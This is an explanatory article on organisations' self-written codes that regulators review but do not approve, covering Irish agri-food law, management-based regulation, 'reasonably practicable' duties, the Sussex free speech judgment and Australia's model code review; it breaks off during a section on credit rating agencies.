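# Self-written codes that outside bodies check but do not approve: what makes them effective

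## What does it mean for a code to be checked but not approved?

A self-written code is a code of conduct, safety plan or similar document that an organisation drafts and adopts for itself. For example, meat processors write plans for keeping bacteria out of their products, and chemical plants write operating procedures to prevent fires and toxic releases. Some organisations write these documents because the law requires it, and others do so voluntarily. In either case, an outside body, usually a regulator, may read the code and comment on it or grade it. The arrangement is review without approval if the code takes effect regardless of that body's opinion. Approval means that the body must accept or register the code before it takes effect, or before the activity it covers may start.

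A regulator that has approved a code shares some responsibility for it and may find it awkward to criticise later. If the regulator has only read the code, it can still criticise it freely, but the organisation can keep its draft even if it is bad. The safety frameworks of frontier AI developers are a current example of this second arrangement. Each company sets out how it will assess severe risks from its models and which safeguards it will apply.

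### From private code to state rule

Codes can be ranked by how much control anyone other than the author has over the text. At the private end is a code that nobody outside the organisation reads and that its author can rewrite or drop without telling anyone. Professions and trade bodies also write private codes for their members. According to LSE's *Codes of conduct*, Martin Lodge's 2016 note of a discussion among regulators, one strong motive is to avoid statutory regulation. Lodge also notes that members who find the code expensive can leave, and that this threat makes the code hard to enforce.

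A regulator can review a firm's plan early or late without approving it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes one arrangement where the firm submits its plan and the regulator keeps it on file, and another where the regulator looks at the plan only during an inspection or after an accident. In both cases, the firm is already free to act on its plan.

Irish consumer law has a mild version of the next step, approval. Under section 88 of the *Consumer Protection Act 2007*, in the Law Reform Commission's revised text (2007), traders may submit a code to the consumer agency, which may approve it if satisfied that it protects consumers' interests and does not conflict with legislation. The section does not forbid traders to operate an unapproved code, but once the agency has approved a code, the trader cannot amend it without the agency's approval. Stricter schemes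 require the regulator to accept a plan before it takes effect, as Canada's did for fish processors when Coglianese and Lazer wrote.

At one extreme, the state writes the rules. Ireland's agriculture minister wrote the *Agricultural and Food Supply Chain (Unfair Trading) Regulations 2023* (Irish Statute Book, 2023), and the companies that must obey them did not help draft them. *Agricultural and Food Supply Chain Bill 2022*, Halligan's (2023) digest of the parent bill for members of parliament, lists the practices such regulations could ban, including late payment and short-notice cancellation of orders for perishable food.

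How strongly a code binds its author is separate from who controls the code. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but firms have no duty to carry out even a certified plan. In Ireland, by contrast, a code that no one has approved can be used in court as evidence against its author.

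### The Irish example, clause by clause

The *Agricultural and Food Supply Chain Act 2023* (Irish Statute Book, 2023) created An Rialálaí Agraibhia, Ireland's Agri-Food Regulator, to promote fairness between businesses that sell food and those that buy it. The Act came into force on 13 December 2023, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *Agri-Food Regulator deadline looms for first compliance reporting* (2024). "Buyer" covers almost anyone who buys agricultural or food products, including public authorities. Suppliers are mostly the weaker party, and the Act requires the regulator to have particular regard to farming, fishing and small food businesses. Section 16, headed *Review of codes*, deals with codes that buyers write.

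Its first three subsections cover submission. A person representing one or more buyers may send a code to the regulator for review, in whatever form the regulator specifies, and must then supply any information the regulator considers necessary. The regulator learns how buyers intend to behave, and the person who submitted the code may get informed advice. Suppliers, whom such a code is supposed to protect, have no part in the process.

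Parliament discussed that omission at the committee stage in February 2023, as the Oireachtas's *Agricultural and Food Supply Chain Bill 2022* (2023) records. The opposition deputy Matt Carthy proposed an amendment to let the regulator ask interested parties to comment on any submitted code. The minister, Charlie McConalogue, was reluctant. He said that submission was voluntary and that the codes were documents "owned by the person providing them". He wanted companies to come in for advice before they adopted a code, and feared that they would stay away if the regulator might circulate their drafts. Carthy answered that his wording imposed no obligation to share anything, and that the people a code was meant to benefit should have some input before a company adopted it. He withdrew the amendment so that both sides could reflect, and the enacted section contains no such power. McConalogue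 pointed out that the regulator could already consult suppliers under its general powers, so the practical loss may be small. Still, the section clearly puts getting companies to submit their codes ahead of giving suppliers a say in them.

Under subsection (4) the regulator "may comment" on a code but does not have to. Section 16 sets no deadline and no standard for judging a code, whereas the consumer statute has a test of consumer interests and consistency with the law. A buyer that writes a code does not have to act on the regulator's comments and can adopt the code unchanged.

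Under subsection (5), the key provision, the regulator's comment or silence implies neither approval nor disapproval and does not inhibit it in using any of its powers. The regulator can therefore comment on parts of a draft without anyone claiming later that it cleared the rest. The code's author gets no safe harbour. A buyer whose code was reviewed can still face unannounced inspection, investigation and prosecution, and Halligan gives the maximum fine in the bill as €10 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater. A supplier can infer nothing about a code's merits from the words "submitted to the Agri-Food Regulator" on a buyer's website. The subsection covers the fact that the regulator commented, but it is less clear what weight a court might give to the content of a comment, such as a written warning that a clause looked unlawful.

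Under subsection (6), a code that buyers have issued is admissible in evidence in any court proceedings, whether or not they submitted it for review, and the court may take it into account in deciding any question about the persons who issued it. A supplier in a dispute with a buyer can therefore use the buyer's own promises as evidence, and a buyer that kept its promises can cite the code in its defence. But because the subsection says "may", the court can give the code little weight, and nothing in section 16 makes breach of a code an offence.

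The phrase "whether or not submitted" protects the review scheme. Under this subsection, legal exposure comes from issuing a code, and submitting the code to the regulator does not add to it. If only submitted codes were admissible, a cautious lawyer would advise clients not to submit theirs. A draft that a buyer submits and then abandons seems to fall outside the subsection, since nobody issued it.

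The wording is also narrower than its counterpart in consumer law. Section 89 of the 2007 Act, in the Law Reform Commission's text, allows a court to use a relevant provision of a code on any question arising in the proceedings. The 2023 wording limits a code's use to questions about those who wrote it, which appears to stop a supplier from using one supermarket's generous code to judge another's conduct. For a general standard, the supplier would look to the guidelines that the regulator may publish under section 15. These are also admissible, but failing to follow them does not by itself make anyone liable.

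### When it makes sense to let firms write the plan

Section 16 does not require anyone to have a code, but many other regimes require firms to write one. Coglianese and Lazer gave this approach its usual name, management-based regulation, meaning rules that require firms to plan and manage a risk themselves, without prescribing the means or the result. They define it by the stage at which the state intervenes. A firm plans, acts and then produces outputs, some of which harm other people. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. Technology-based regulation applies when the firm acts, and specifies equipment or steps, while performance-based regulation applies to the outputs, for instance by limiting workers' exposure to a chemical.

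Their main food example is HACCP (Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points). A processor has to list the hazards at each stage of production and identify the critical control points, which are the stages where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point, it sets a limit, decides how and how often to check it, and writes down what it will do if a reading breaches the limit. It also keeps records for inspectors. The United States Department of Agriculture does not approve these plans in advance, but it can later find a firm in violation because its plan was inadequate. As under subsection (5), the plan takes effect without the regulator's approval, and the firm bears the risk that it is a poor one.

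Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to do well when firms are varied and the results the public cares about are hard to monitor. They argue that if a regulator can measure outputs cheaply and accurately, it should set a performance standard and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it. If firms have similar operations and stable technology, the regulator can work out one good method and require it of everyone. Where neither condition holds, both kinds of rule work poorly, and the people who know most about the risk are inside the firms. In food processing, for example, laboratory results can arrive after perishable meat has left the plant, and even two makers of the same fruit juice differ in their ingredients, machinery and buildings.

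These conditions show where the alternatives are weak, but not that firms' own plans will be good. Coglianese and Lazer recommend the approach where technology and performance standards are not feasible, "if nowhere else", but warn that the same circumstances may also make it hard for government to tell what good management is.

Coglianese and Lazer also model whether a firm will plan at all, which bears on how much an outside body can safely do with a self-written code. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's net payoff from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only after planning, so it decides whether to plan using the expected value, E(M). If E(M) exceeds C and M turns out to be positive, the firm plans and follows through without any law. If E(M) is below C but M would be positive, the state only needs to require planning, because the firm will then act on what it finds. If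 E(M) exceeds C but M turns out to be negative, the firm plans voluntarily but does not carry out the plan, so the state must require it to follow through. If E(M) is below C and M would be negative, the state must require both. Coglianese and Lazer think this last case is probably the most common.

If a regulator forces firms to act on what planning reveals but doesn't require them to plan, they may choose not to plan. In the paper's own example, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a saving of $1 million. Its expected value, E(M), is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force the firm to carry out at a cost of $2 million, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to plan. Ireland's admissibility rule creates a weaker form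 of the same incentive, because a buyer that issues a code gives its opponents a piece of evidence.

### Why a legislature might withhold approval

Under enforced self-regulation, a firm writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and breaches are punishable. Coglianese and Lazer credit the term to John Braithwaite's 1982 work and treat the concept as closely related to their own. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because a regulator that must approve a rule before it takes effect has a different job from one that may comment on it. Requiring approval seems stronger in principle. Nobody in the committee's exchange on section 16 discussed why the Irish regulator should not approve codes, but comparison with other schemes suggests some reasons.

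One reason for not approving a code is lack of expertise. Approving a plan means vouching for it, and legislatures tend to turn to self-written plans where the regulator knows less than the firm. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report on meat and poultry plants by the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of the United States Congress. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. Ireland's Agri-Food Regulator is also small, with 17 staff at the end of 2025 and five more allocated for 2026, according to Agriland's *Agri-Food Regulator opened 25 investigations in 2025*. Halligan counts about 2,000 food and drink producers in the sector it oversees.

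Requiring approval also causes delay. Officials in two of the department's largest inspection offices told the same auditors that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Because the plants did not need approval, they could operate in the meantime on plans that nobody had evaluated. If they had needed approval first, they would have had to wait for it, and again for every later change to a plan. Coglianese and Lazer think money explains why the American fish regulator checked plans afterwards while its better-funded Canadian counterpart approved them beforehand.

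The third worry is that approval shields the firm later. Section 88 of Ireland's consumer statute explicitly allows this. If a trader has signed up to an approved code with its own complaints procedure, the agency may defer a complaint against the trader until that procedure has run its course, and a court may defer an application for a prohibition order or a consumer's action for damages. The trader gets a delay, not immunity, and the agency can withdraw its approval if the code fails consumers in practice. But an agency that wants to attack the code must first explain why it accepted it. Subsection (5) of the food statute rules out the argument that the agency had already accepted the code.

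Withholding approval has disadvantages too. Coglianese and Lazer see a case for involving the regulator early when it is hard to specify in advance what an acceptable plan looks like, or when firms are likely to write plans only for show. Early involvement, they add, also lets a regulator pass on what it has learned from other firms. A regulator that can comment on codes but not approve them can still share these lessons, provided that firms submit their codes and it has the staff to read them. Its comments do much less to prevent codes written only for show, since a firm can ignore the comments or never submit its code.

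## How much does a duty to comply "as far as practicable" demand?

An organisation with a strict code can still have a lot of leeway, because the duty to follow the code is often qualified by a phrase such as "so far as reasonably practicable". Safety statutes, university regulation and AI developers' frameworks all contain such qualifiers. Drafters cannot foresee every situation and need some way to excuse the impossible, but a loosely worded qualifier can excuse almost any failure to comply. How much a qualifier excuses depends on its exact wording and on who has to prove that nothing more could be done.

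In English law, "practicable" on its own is the strictest of the common wordings. A measure is practicable if people can carry it out with the knowledge and equipment available at the time, even if it is expensive. "Reasonably practicable" demands less because it takes cost into account. "Best efforts" belongs to contract law, where English drafters usually write "best endeavours". A party that tries hard enough but fails has still kept such a promise. The effort can be expensive. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held Blackpool Airport to its promise to use best endeavours to promote the airline Jet2's low-cost flights, even though handling flights outside normal hours lost the airport money.

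### Weighing cost against risk

The leading case on "reasonably practicable" is Edwards v National Coal Board, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Mining law required the board to keep such roads secure unless it was not reasonably practicable to do so. Lord Justice Asquith said the employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out the precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk. Asquith added that the employer must make this comparison before the accident, so reasons thought up afterwards are unlikely to count.

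Suppose a safety measure costs £1 million and would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths, and preventing one death is worth £2 million. The benefit is £200,000, so the cost is five times the benefit. The measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under Edwards, the answer depends on how many times the benefit the cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate. If the factor is 3, the employer has to spend up to £600,000 and can refuse this measure, but if it is 10, the limit rises to £2 million and the employer must pay for it.

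The judges in Edwards did not name a factor, and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has not fixed a single one. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis starts from the factors the regulator gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. On those figures, the employer in the example could refuse the measure if only its own workers were at risk, but not if its neighbours faced a high risk. The executive has published a value for a prevented death of about £1.3 million at 2003 prices, so £2 million is plausible after two decades of inflation. The result is the same for any value between £1 million and about £3.3 million, because the cost is then between 3 and 10 times the benefit.

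The risk estimate, which usually comes from the firm, can also change the result. If the firm puts the expected deaths at 0.04 instead of 0.1, the cost becomes 12.5 times the benefit, and the firm can refuse the measure even with a factor of 10. An outside reviewer who sees only the words "not reasonably practicable" cannot spot this. In most cases the executive avoids the problem by expecting firms to follow established good practice in their industry, whatever their own calculations show.

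In British safety prosecutions, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The court in Edwards likewise put the burden of proof on the coal board. An employer that kept no record of its reasoning is therefore in a weak position. The same wording is less demanding if a regulator has to prove that a further step was practicable, because the firm holds most of the information.

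### The free speech duty on English universities

English universities write their own free speech codes, and a regulator applies the qualifier "reasonably practicable" to them. The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 requires each governing body to maintain a code of practice covering its values, its procedures for meetings and other activities, the conduct it expects, and the exceptional cases in which event organisers must pay for security. It must also take reasonably practicable steps to secure lawful speech for students, staff, members and visiting speakers, with particular regard to the importance of free speech. Its duty to make sure that people follow the code is also limited to reasonably practicable steps.

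A university's code takes effect without the regulator's approval. The regulator explains how it expects to judge compliance in the Office for Students' *Regulatory advice 24* (2025), guidance that took effect on 1 August 2025 and that it revised a year later. The assessment has three steps:

1. The university decides whether the speech is within the law. All speech is lawful unless legislation or the courts restrict it, and a university cannot make speech unlawful through its own rules or contracts.
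2. It looks for reasonably practicable steps to secure the speech, and takes them. This can mean acting, for example by rewriting a policy, or holding back, for example by not cancelling a lecture.
3. If it is still interfering with the speech, it checks that the interference is "prescribed by law" and proportionate under the European Convention on Human Rights.

An interference is prescribed by law if it has a basis in English law and the rule behind it is accessible and precise enough for people to foresee how it will apply. University regulations can meet this condition. A measure is proportionate if its aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, it is rationally connected to that aim, no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim, and its benefit outweighs the harm to the people affected.

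Unlike the safety calculation, this assessment uses no numbers, because there is no agreed way to put a figure on the loss from a cancelled lecture. The Office for Students instead limits the factors a university may weigh. The effect on free speech is always relevant. Legal and regulatory requirements, physical safety and the university's essential functions (teaching, learning, research, and the administration and resources that support them) are usually relevant too. Cost therefore matters mainly when it threatens those functions, and the Office for Students warns that universities may have to incur significant costs to defend their researchers' freedom.

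The regulator considers two kinds of reason likely to be irrelevant. One is the viewpoint expressed, including whether it offends people, conflicts with the university's values or displeases donors, governments or students. The other is damage to the university's reputation. These exclusions make the qualifier much stricter, because a university under pressure to cancel an event may well have these concerns.

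Some of the regulator's invented examples show how far the duty goes. In one, a university would probably breach the duty by cancelling an American senator's lecture because groups elsewhere in the country threaten violence, when there is no risk on its own campus. The regulator relies on an earlier ruling about the University of Liverpool, in which the court reasoned that threats of disorder in London should not stop a meeting in Liverpool. In another example, staff cancel a visiting speaker's seminar on animal experiments after learning of a credible threat to her only hours beforehand. They may have had no alternative by then, but the speaker had already warned the organisers, and a working system for passing on warnings would have left time to arrange security. The university should probably have had such a system, so it cannot justify the cancellation by an emergency that its own lack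 of planning caused.

A university's lawyers could reasonably ask whether the exclusions make reputation irrelevant or just give it very little weight. Most universities are charities, and the law firm Bates Wells (2026) points out that a charity's most basic legal obligation is to pursue its aims, while the Charity Commission regards reputation as something trustees should consider. The Office for Students accepts that trustees may have to balance the two, but thinks it very unlikely that reputation would outweigh free speech.

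### The fine on Sussex and the court's answer

The regulator's main attempt to enforce the "as far as practicable" qualifier predates the new duties. In March 2025 it fined the University of Sussex £585,000, after saying that the university's policy on trans and non-binary equality had a "chilling effect" on free speech, as the BBC's *Be ready to be shocked and offended at university, students told* reported. The regulator had begun investigating in October 2021, after students protested against Kathleen Stock, a philosophy professor with gender-critical views. It examined the university's documents and made no finding on how the university had treated her.

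The regulator based the fine on two conditions that universities must meet to stay registered. Condition E1 requires a university's governing documents to uphold certain principles, including that the governing body takes reasonably practicable steps to secure lawful speech. The regulator reviewed the text of the equality policy and found that three versions failed this condition. Condition E2(i) requires a university to have adequate arrangements for following its governing documents. For this condition, the regulator examined the university's conduct and found that it had broken its own rules about who could approve policies, including one version of its free speech code.

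Sussex sought judicial review in May 2025 on grounds that the parties grouped under five headings. It argued that:

- the equality policy was not a governing document, so condition E1 did not apply to it
- only the university's Visitor, an ancient office held by the King, could interpret its internal rules
- the regulator had misunderstood free speech and academic freedom
- the regulator should not have made formal findings and imposed a penalty as it did, partly because the university had already remedied the alleged breaches
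- the regulator had made up its mind in advance.

In *The University of Sussex v The Office for Students* (2026), which the High Court decided on 29 April, Mrs Justice Lieven rejected the argument about the Visitor but found the decision unlawful under each of the other headings. She gave "governing documents" a narrow meaning. According to the University of Sussex's *Summary of the Judgment*, which its own barristers wrote, the term covers documents such as a charter and statutes but not ordinary policies. This part of the ruling probably matters less under the 2023 Act, because the new duty applies to any measure or decision that affects speech.

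Her reading of the qualifier is likely to last longer. She held that a university complies if it does what is reasonably practicable to protect the speech and keeps any restrictions proportionate. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group that intervened in the case, had argued that proportionality did not need to be assessed. The regulator had relied on the policy's restriction of lawful speech, although its own guidance accepted that universities could sometimes restrict such speech.

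The High Court also found that the regulator had read the policy too narrowly. The 2023 version contained a safeguarding statement, and Sussex had a separate free speech code, which the regulator's own guidance treats as a university's definitive statement on the subject. According to Sussex's barristers, the final decision didn't mention the code. Anyone who assesses a self-written code clause by clause can make the same mistake, because a clause that looks oppressive on its own may be harmless if another document overrides it. Not every clause is harmless in context, however. Sussex accepted that the 2018 version of the policy breached condition E1 because of a passage on positive representation, although other errors still made the regulator's finding on that version unlawful.

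The academic freedom principle protected staff from being in jeopardy of losing their jobs or privileges, and the court held that the risk of disciplinary proceedings was not enough to put them in jeopardy. Universities should be careful about relying on this, because the definition in the 2023 Act also covers harm to an academic's chances of promotion or of getting a different job at the university.

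The regulator also had to consider whether Sussex had remedied the breaches, but did not. Sussex's barristers say that the university had revised the policy more than ten months before the final decision. As evidence of the regulator's closed mind, the court pointed to its search for a test case that would "send a strong signal" and its refusal to discuss a settlement unless the university accepted every alleged breach. About ten other universities had adopted the same or very similar policies from a charity's template, but the regulator wrote to universities using the template only after it published its decision against Sussex.

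The court agreed with the regulator on some points. It accepted that the regulator could reasonably call the harm "significant and severe", and confirmed that the regulator could examine whether a university follows its own internal rules. The regulator will not appeal, according to EdCentral's *University of Sussex judicial review*.

### What the August 2026 guidance changed

After the judgment, the regulator said the court had "broadly endorsed" the approach in its guidance, as quoted in FE Week's *Sussex ruling is a warning shot for the OfS*. But Wonkhe (2026), a higher education policy website, said the issues the regulator had lost included how the guidance's legal framework was supposed to work. Both have a point, because the judge used the regulator's three-step approach to explain what compliance requires, but her explanation didn't quite match the published version.

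The mismatch was in how a university moved from step 2 to step 3. Under the Office for Students' *Regulatory advice 24* (2025) as it stood that November, a university that found a reasonably practicable step had to take it and not restrict the speech. It considered proportionality only if it found no such step. Since 5 August 2026, a university has had to take the practicable steps and then test whether any remaining interference is proportionate.

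Times Higher Education's *OfS softens free speech approach as complaints scheme nears* (2026) reports that the regulator called its changes "minor updates". Doyle Clayton's *OfS updates freedom of speech duties* (2026), a law firm's note, describes this change as subtle but important, because universities often secure speech and regulate it at the same time. In a new example in the guidance, a university forbids a medical student on a hospital placement to share political views with patients but lets her argue about politics in the debating society. The old flowchart did not clearly cover this arrangement, because the university had both taken a practicable step and restricted speech. The university can now defend the arrangement, but it has to justify the restriction even though it secured her speech elsewhere.

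Under the revision, a university that is a public authority does not breach its duty by restricting speech that it could secure only by violating someone else's Convention rights. Speech aimed at destroying the rights of others falls outside the duty altogether, though only in extreme cases. The redrafting is incomplete, because one paragraph still follows the order of the earlier version and introduces the proportionality test for cases where there are "no reasonably practicable steps".

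### What an outsider can check

The guidance's section on security costs shows how a code's wording affects how easily outsiders can check decisions made under it. Universities may pass these costs on to organisers only in exceptional circumstances, which each university defines in its code. One imaginary college defines them to include events with exceptionally offensive views. Another passes on only the costs above a fixed sum, set high enough that events rarely reach it. An outsider can check the second college's decisions by comparing the invoice with the fixed sum, but has no similar way to settle whether views are exceptionally offensive. The Office for Students also expects universities to give the organiser a written summary of the calculation and, where reasonably practicable, a chance to appeal to an independent reviewer.

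Most decisions cannot be settled by calculation, and for these the best evidence is a reason recorded at the time. The regulator advises universities to record every decision likely to have a substantial effect on free speech, show how they had particular regard to the importance of free speech, and keep the record long enough for a court or regulator to examine it. It also suggests written reasons for academic appointments, promotions and dismissals where concerns about academic freedom might arise.

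In one example without such a record, a professor wants to interview former police officers who took part in torture. Her university's ethics committee approves the research on condition that she leaves out officers who trained at the university, and its minutes give no reason. Emails released under freedom of information law show that staff were worried about the university's reputation, an excluded factor. If the committee had been required to record its reason, it would have had to admit the real one or invent another. An invented reason could still mislead a reviewer, but it would give them a specific claim to test against the emails.

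Records may also have some of the effect that the burden of proof has in safety law. The guidance does not require a university to prove that a further step was impracticable, and Sussex's barristers say that the judge criticised the regulator for assuming that the university might act unlawfully. But a university that cannot produce its reasons will struggle to show that it gave free speech particular regard. A complaints scheme for staff, members and visiting speakers, with a start date of 1 September 2026, makes it more likely that universities will have to produce those reasons. They have 90 days to investigate a complaint themselves before the regulator looks at it. Bates Wells notes that they may then have only 14 days to answer the regulator's enquiries, which makes good record-keeping important.

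The regulator did no better in the Sussex case. A separate committee made the final decision, but it adopted the investigators' draft in full, and the High Court found no evidence that the committee had considered the case independently enough to make up for the regulator's closed mind.

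## How do outside reviewers check a self-written code, and what do they miss?

A reviewer can learn what an organisation has promised by reading its code, but checking whether it keeps those promises takes longer, costs more and usually requires a legal power to see internal records. The table lists five checks, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Evidence the reviewer needs | What the reviewer still cannot tell |
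|---|---|---|
| Does the code exist? | The published document, or the organisation's word | Whether the code contains anything useful |
| Does its text meet the standard? | The code, the standard, and any other policy that could override the code | Whether staff know the code or follow it |
| Are procedures and staff in place? | Job descriptions, budgets, training records, interviews | Whether people use the procedures when it is inconvenient |
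| Did sampled decisions follow the code? | Files, minutes and emails that the reviewer selects | Whether unrecorded decisions followed it, and whether the code is any good |
| Did outcomes improve? | Measurements before and after, ideally with a comparison group | Whether the code caused the change, if other things changed too |

A text review compares a code's wording with a standard or model. A conduct review compares what the organisation does with what its code says, so the reviewer has to examine real decisions. A check of procedures and staff goes further than a text review but doesn't establish how the organisation behaves, because a complaints office can exist for years without upholding a complaint.

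Even a simple check of whether firms have adopted or published a code can be useful. By 2006 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had identified 12 small national credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Ten of them had not adopted or published a code based on the international model, according to the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR, 2006).

As the Sussex case showed, a text review also has to cover any other documents that change the code's effect.

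In a conduct review, a reviewer who checks only a small sample can easily miss a problem. Suppose 5% of an organisation's decisions break its code. A reviewer who picks n decisions at random finds at least one breach with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Checking 20 decisions gives a probability of about 64%, and reaching 95% takes 59. This assumes that the reviewer chooses the files, that the files record what happened, and that the reviewer has no reason to overlook a breach, such as being paid by the organisation. If the organisation chooses the files, a larger sample may not help.

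Outcomes matter most, but when the harm is rare, reviewers need many years of results to learn anything from them. If a firm has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a good code halves that chance, the probability of five years without a disaster rises only from about 95% to 97.5%. A clean five-year record is therefore almost no evidence that the code works.

### Australian universities and the model free speech code

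Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia, reviewed free speech in higher education for the Australian government and reported in March 2019. He concluded that the evidence did not support claims of a free speech crisis on campus. He was more concerned about vague university rules, such as those against harming a university's "good repute", because officials could use them to restrict speech. He proposed a voluntary model code to limit that risk. Universities Australia, which represents most of the country's universities, told the government that the universities would adopt the code, adapt it or make sure their policies reflected its principles.

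The promise was so loose that it was hard to say when a university had kept it. In August 2020 the education minister asked Sally Walker, an emeritus professor, to check. Walker (2020), in *Review of the Adoption of the Model Code on Freedom of Speech*, described the main task as "a technical validation" of universities' policies against the code, so she was mainly reviewing the text of the policies.

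She wrote to the vice-chancellors of all 42 universities, and 34 made submissions. The education department had already compared the policies of 22 universities with the code, and had asked them to check its assessments and explain any differences. Walker also consulted the higher education regulator, the council of university chancellors and Human Rights Watch, among others. She did not look for copied wording, because the universities had not promised to copy the code. Instead, she identified four central concepts in it and asked whether each university's policies:

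- treated academic freedom as a defining value and free speech as a paramount one
- dealt with both freedoms clearly, comprehensively and authoritatively
- set out umbrella principles to guide all the university's other rules
- stopped broadly worded rules and discretions from eroding either freedom.

Walker called a university's policies fully aligned only if they were consistent with all four concepts. She reached these results:

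| What the university reported | Walker's assessment | Number of universities |
|---|---|---|
| It had finished | Fully aligned | 9 |
| It had finished | Mostly aligned, with a few gaps | 14 |
| It had finished | Partly aligned, with significant gaps | 4 |
| It had finished | Not aligned | 6 |
| It had not finished | Draft policies would be fully aligned | 2 |
| It had not finished | Not yet aligned | 6 |
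| No response | None | 1 |

A reviewer relying on the universities' own reports would have counted 33 of the 42 (79%) as finished. Walker's reading of the texts found nine (21%) fully aligned, and five of those still had one or two minor points to fix. The gap is smaller if mostly aligned texts also count, since 23 of the 33 met that standard, but the other ten had significant gaps or worse.

Many of the gaps came from a few added words. Thirteen of the 33 limited academic freedom to a person's area of expertise, or to speech that met scholarly or professional standards, without defining those terms. Eight required people to follow the university's code of conduct when exercising their freedoms, and such codes often called for "constructive" criticism or protection of the university's reputation. Three introduced the list of permitted restrictions with the word "including", so they could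 add others later. Some universities were also reluctant to give up a general discretion to turn away visiting speakers, but none gave Walker an example of when it would need that discretion.

Walker thought that some universities had not fully understood the model code, and she did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Her report also shows that a text review can depend heavily on help from the organisation under review. Seven universities had scattered their rules on free speech across documents such as strategic plans, employment agreements and policies on hiring rooms. She wrote that for some universities it would have been extremely difficult even to identify the relevant policies without their help. A student or visiting speaker looking for the rules would not have had that help.

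### "Reasonably practicable" in the model code

The model code's practicability qualifier appears in only one of the clauses on how the code affects other university rules. That clause requires a university to interpret and apply its other policies in line with the code's principles "so far as is reasonably practicable". The next two clauses require, without that limit, that anyone who uses a discretion under those policies follow the principles, and that the code prevail over any policy that conflicts with it. If a university cannot practicably read an old policy in line with the code, it must therefore set the policy aside to the extent of the conflict. A university thus has much less room to excuse a failure under this qualifier than under the English one.

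Some universities objected that if the code overrode their other policies, they could no longer be sure how those policies would operate. Walker saw some substance in this and recommended letting a university leave out the overriding clauses if it confirmed that it had brought all its existing policies into line with the principles. Such a university no longer needs the qualifier, but an outsider can verify its confirmation only by reading every policy. La Trobe University, which Walker praised as an example of good practice, had 310 policies. Its staff assessed them all, revised some and withdrew three policies or procedures.

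### Did the Australian policies work?

Walker acknowledged that even if a university adopts the model code unchanged, some staff may not understand or apply it. The president of a student association told her that the vast majority of staff and students at their university probably did not know it had a code. Walker suggested covering free speech in induction programmes and at regular meetings. She thought a vice-chancellor's statements mattered far less than how the vice-chancellor responded when someone challenged free speech, for example by demanding that the university censure an academic.

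She had little evidence about what universities did in such cases. The higher education regulator told her that about 1% of the roughly 500 concerns it received in 2019–20 related to free intellectual inquiry. That is about five across 42 universities. Problems may have been rare, but people who have never heard of a code are also unlikely to complain that someone broke it.

Walker listed several incidents from the press but did not investigate them, because her terms of reference were about policies. The University of New South Wales, one of the 33 that reported they had finished, had removed a social media post linking to an article on human rights in Hong Kong, and its vice-chancellor apologised. Walker also listed an allegation that the University of Sydney cancelled an activist's lecture after Morocco's embassy raised concerns, though she cited Sydney's free speech charter as an example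 of good drafting. The allegation shows that rating a university's text cannot settle questions about its conduct, but it is not evidence that the charter failed, because it dates from September 2019, when the university was still working on its response to the model code.

Apart from her three examples of good practice, Walker did not publish ratings for individual universities. Readers therefore could not check whether incidents were more common where policies were weak, although there were too few press reports to settle the question anyway. Universities with poor ratings also faced less public pressure than if she had named them.

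### What changed after Walker's review

The government released the report in December 2020 and sent each university its own assessment. The Australian Government's formal response, *Review of Adoption of the Model Code on Freedom of Speech*, accepted all five of Walker's recommendations and hinted at further regulation if universities did not act on her advice. It said a number of universities had since sent updates, but not how many had changed their policies or what they had changed, and it gave no new count to compare with the original nine. The number of universities that had reported finishing is also slightly uncertain, because the minister's foreword gives 32 while the response's table adds up to Walker's 33.

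One accepted recommendation was that each university's governing body publish an annual statement on free speech. A panel of chancellors agreed to draft a template. Walker proposed only one compulsory item, which would require the governing body to name the university's main free speech policy and say whether it considers the policy consistent with the model code. The university would therefore be reviewing its own text. Her optional items would reveal more about conduct, including any incidents that had worried the governing body that year and how the university handled them.

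She took the idea from the Canadian province of Ontario, whose government told universities in August 2018 to adopt free speech policies by January 2019 or risk losing funding. All of them met the deadline, and their policies passed a text review. They then had to report each year on how they were carrying out the policies, and in the first round some left out required information because they had no template. Getting comparable information about how the policies were used took more work than getting universities to adopt them.

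### Credit rating agencies before the financial crisis

Investors use credit ratings to decide which bonds to buy, but the borrower usually pays for the rating, so an agency has a reason to please the borrower. In December 2004 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national market regulators, published a model code to deal with such conflicts of interest. Moody's, Standard & Poor's, Fitch and the smaller agency DBRS wrote their own codes based on it. They could depart from a provision if they explained why.

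In March 2005, CESR advised the European Commission not to regulate the agencies for the time being. Instead, it agreed a voluntary arrangement with them. Each agency would publish a yearly letter listing where it departed from IOSCO's code, meet CESR once a year, and explain any substantial incident to the national regulator concerned.

CESR originally planned to assess compliance by reviewing the rating agencies' published codes, as its chairman told the Commission in a July 2006 letter (*Credit Rating Agencies*, 2006). The Commission also wanted to know how the agencies applied the codes from day to day. CESR had no supervisory powers over the agencies, so it relied on what people were willing to tell it. It sent the agencies written questions, met each of them in Stockholm and put a questionnaire for market participants on its website. About 17 participants replied to the questionnaire,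 several of them trade associations.

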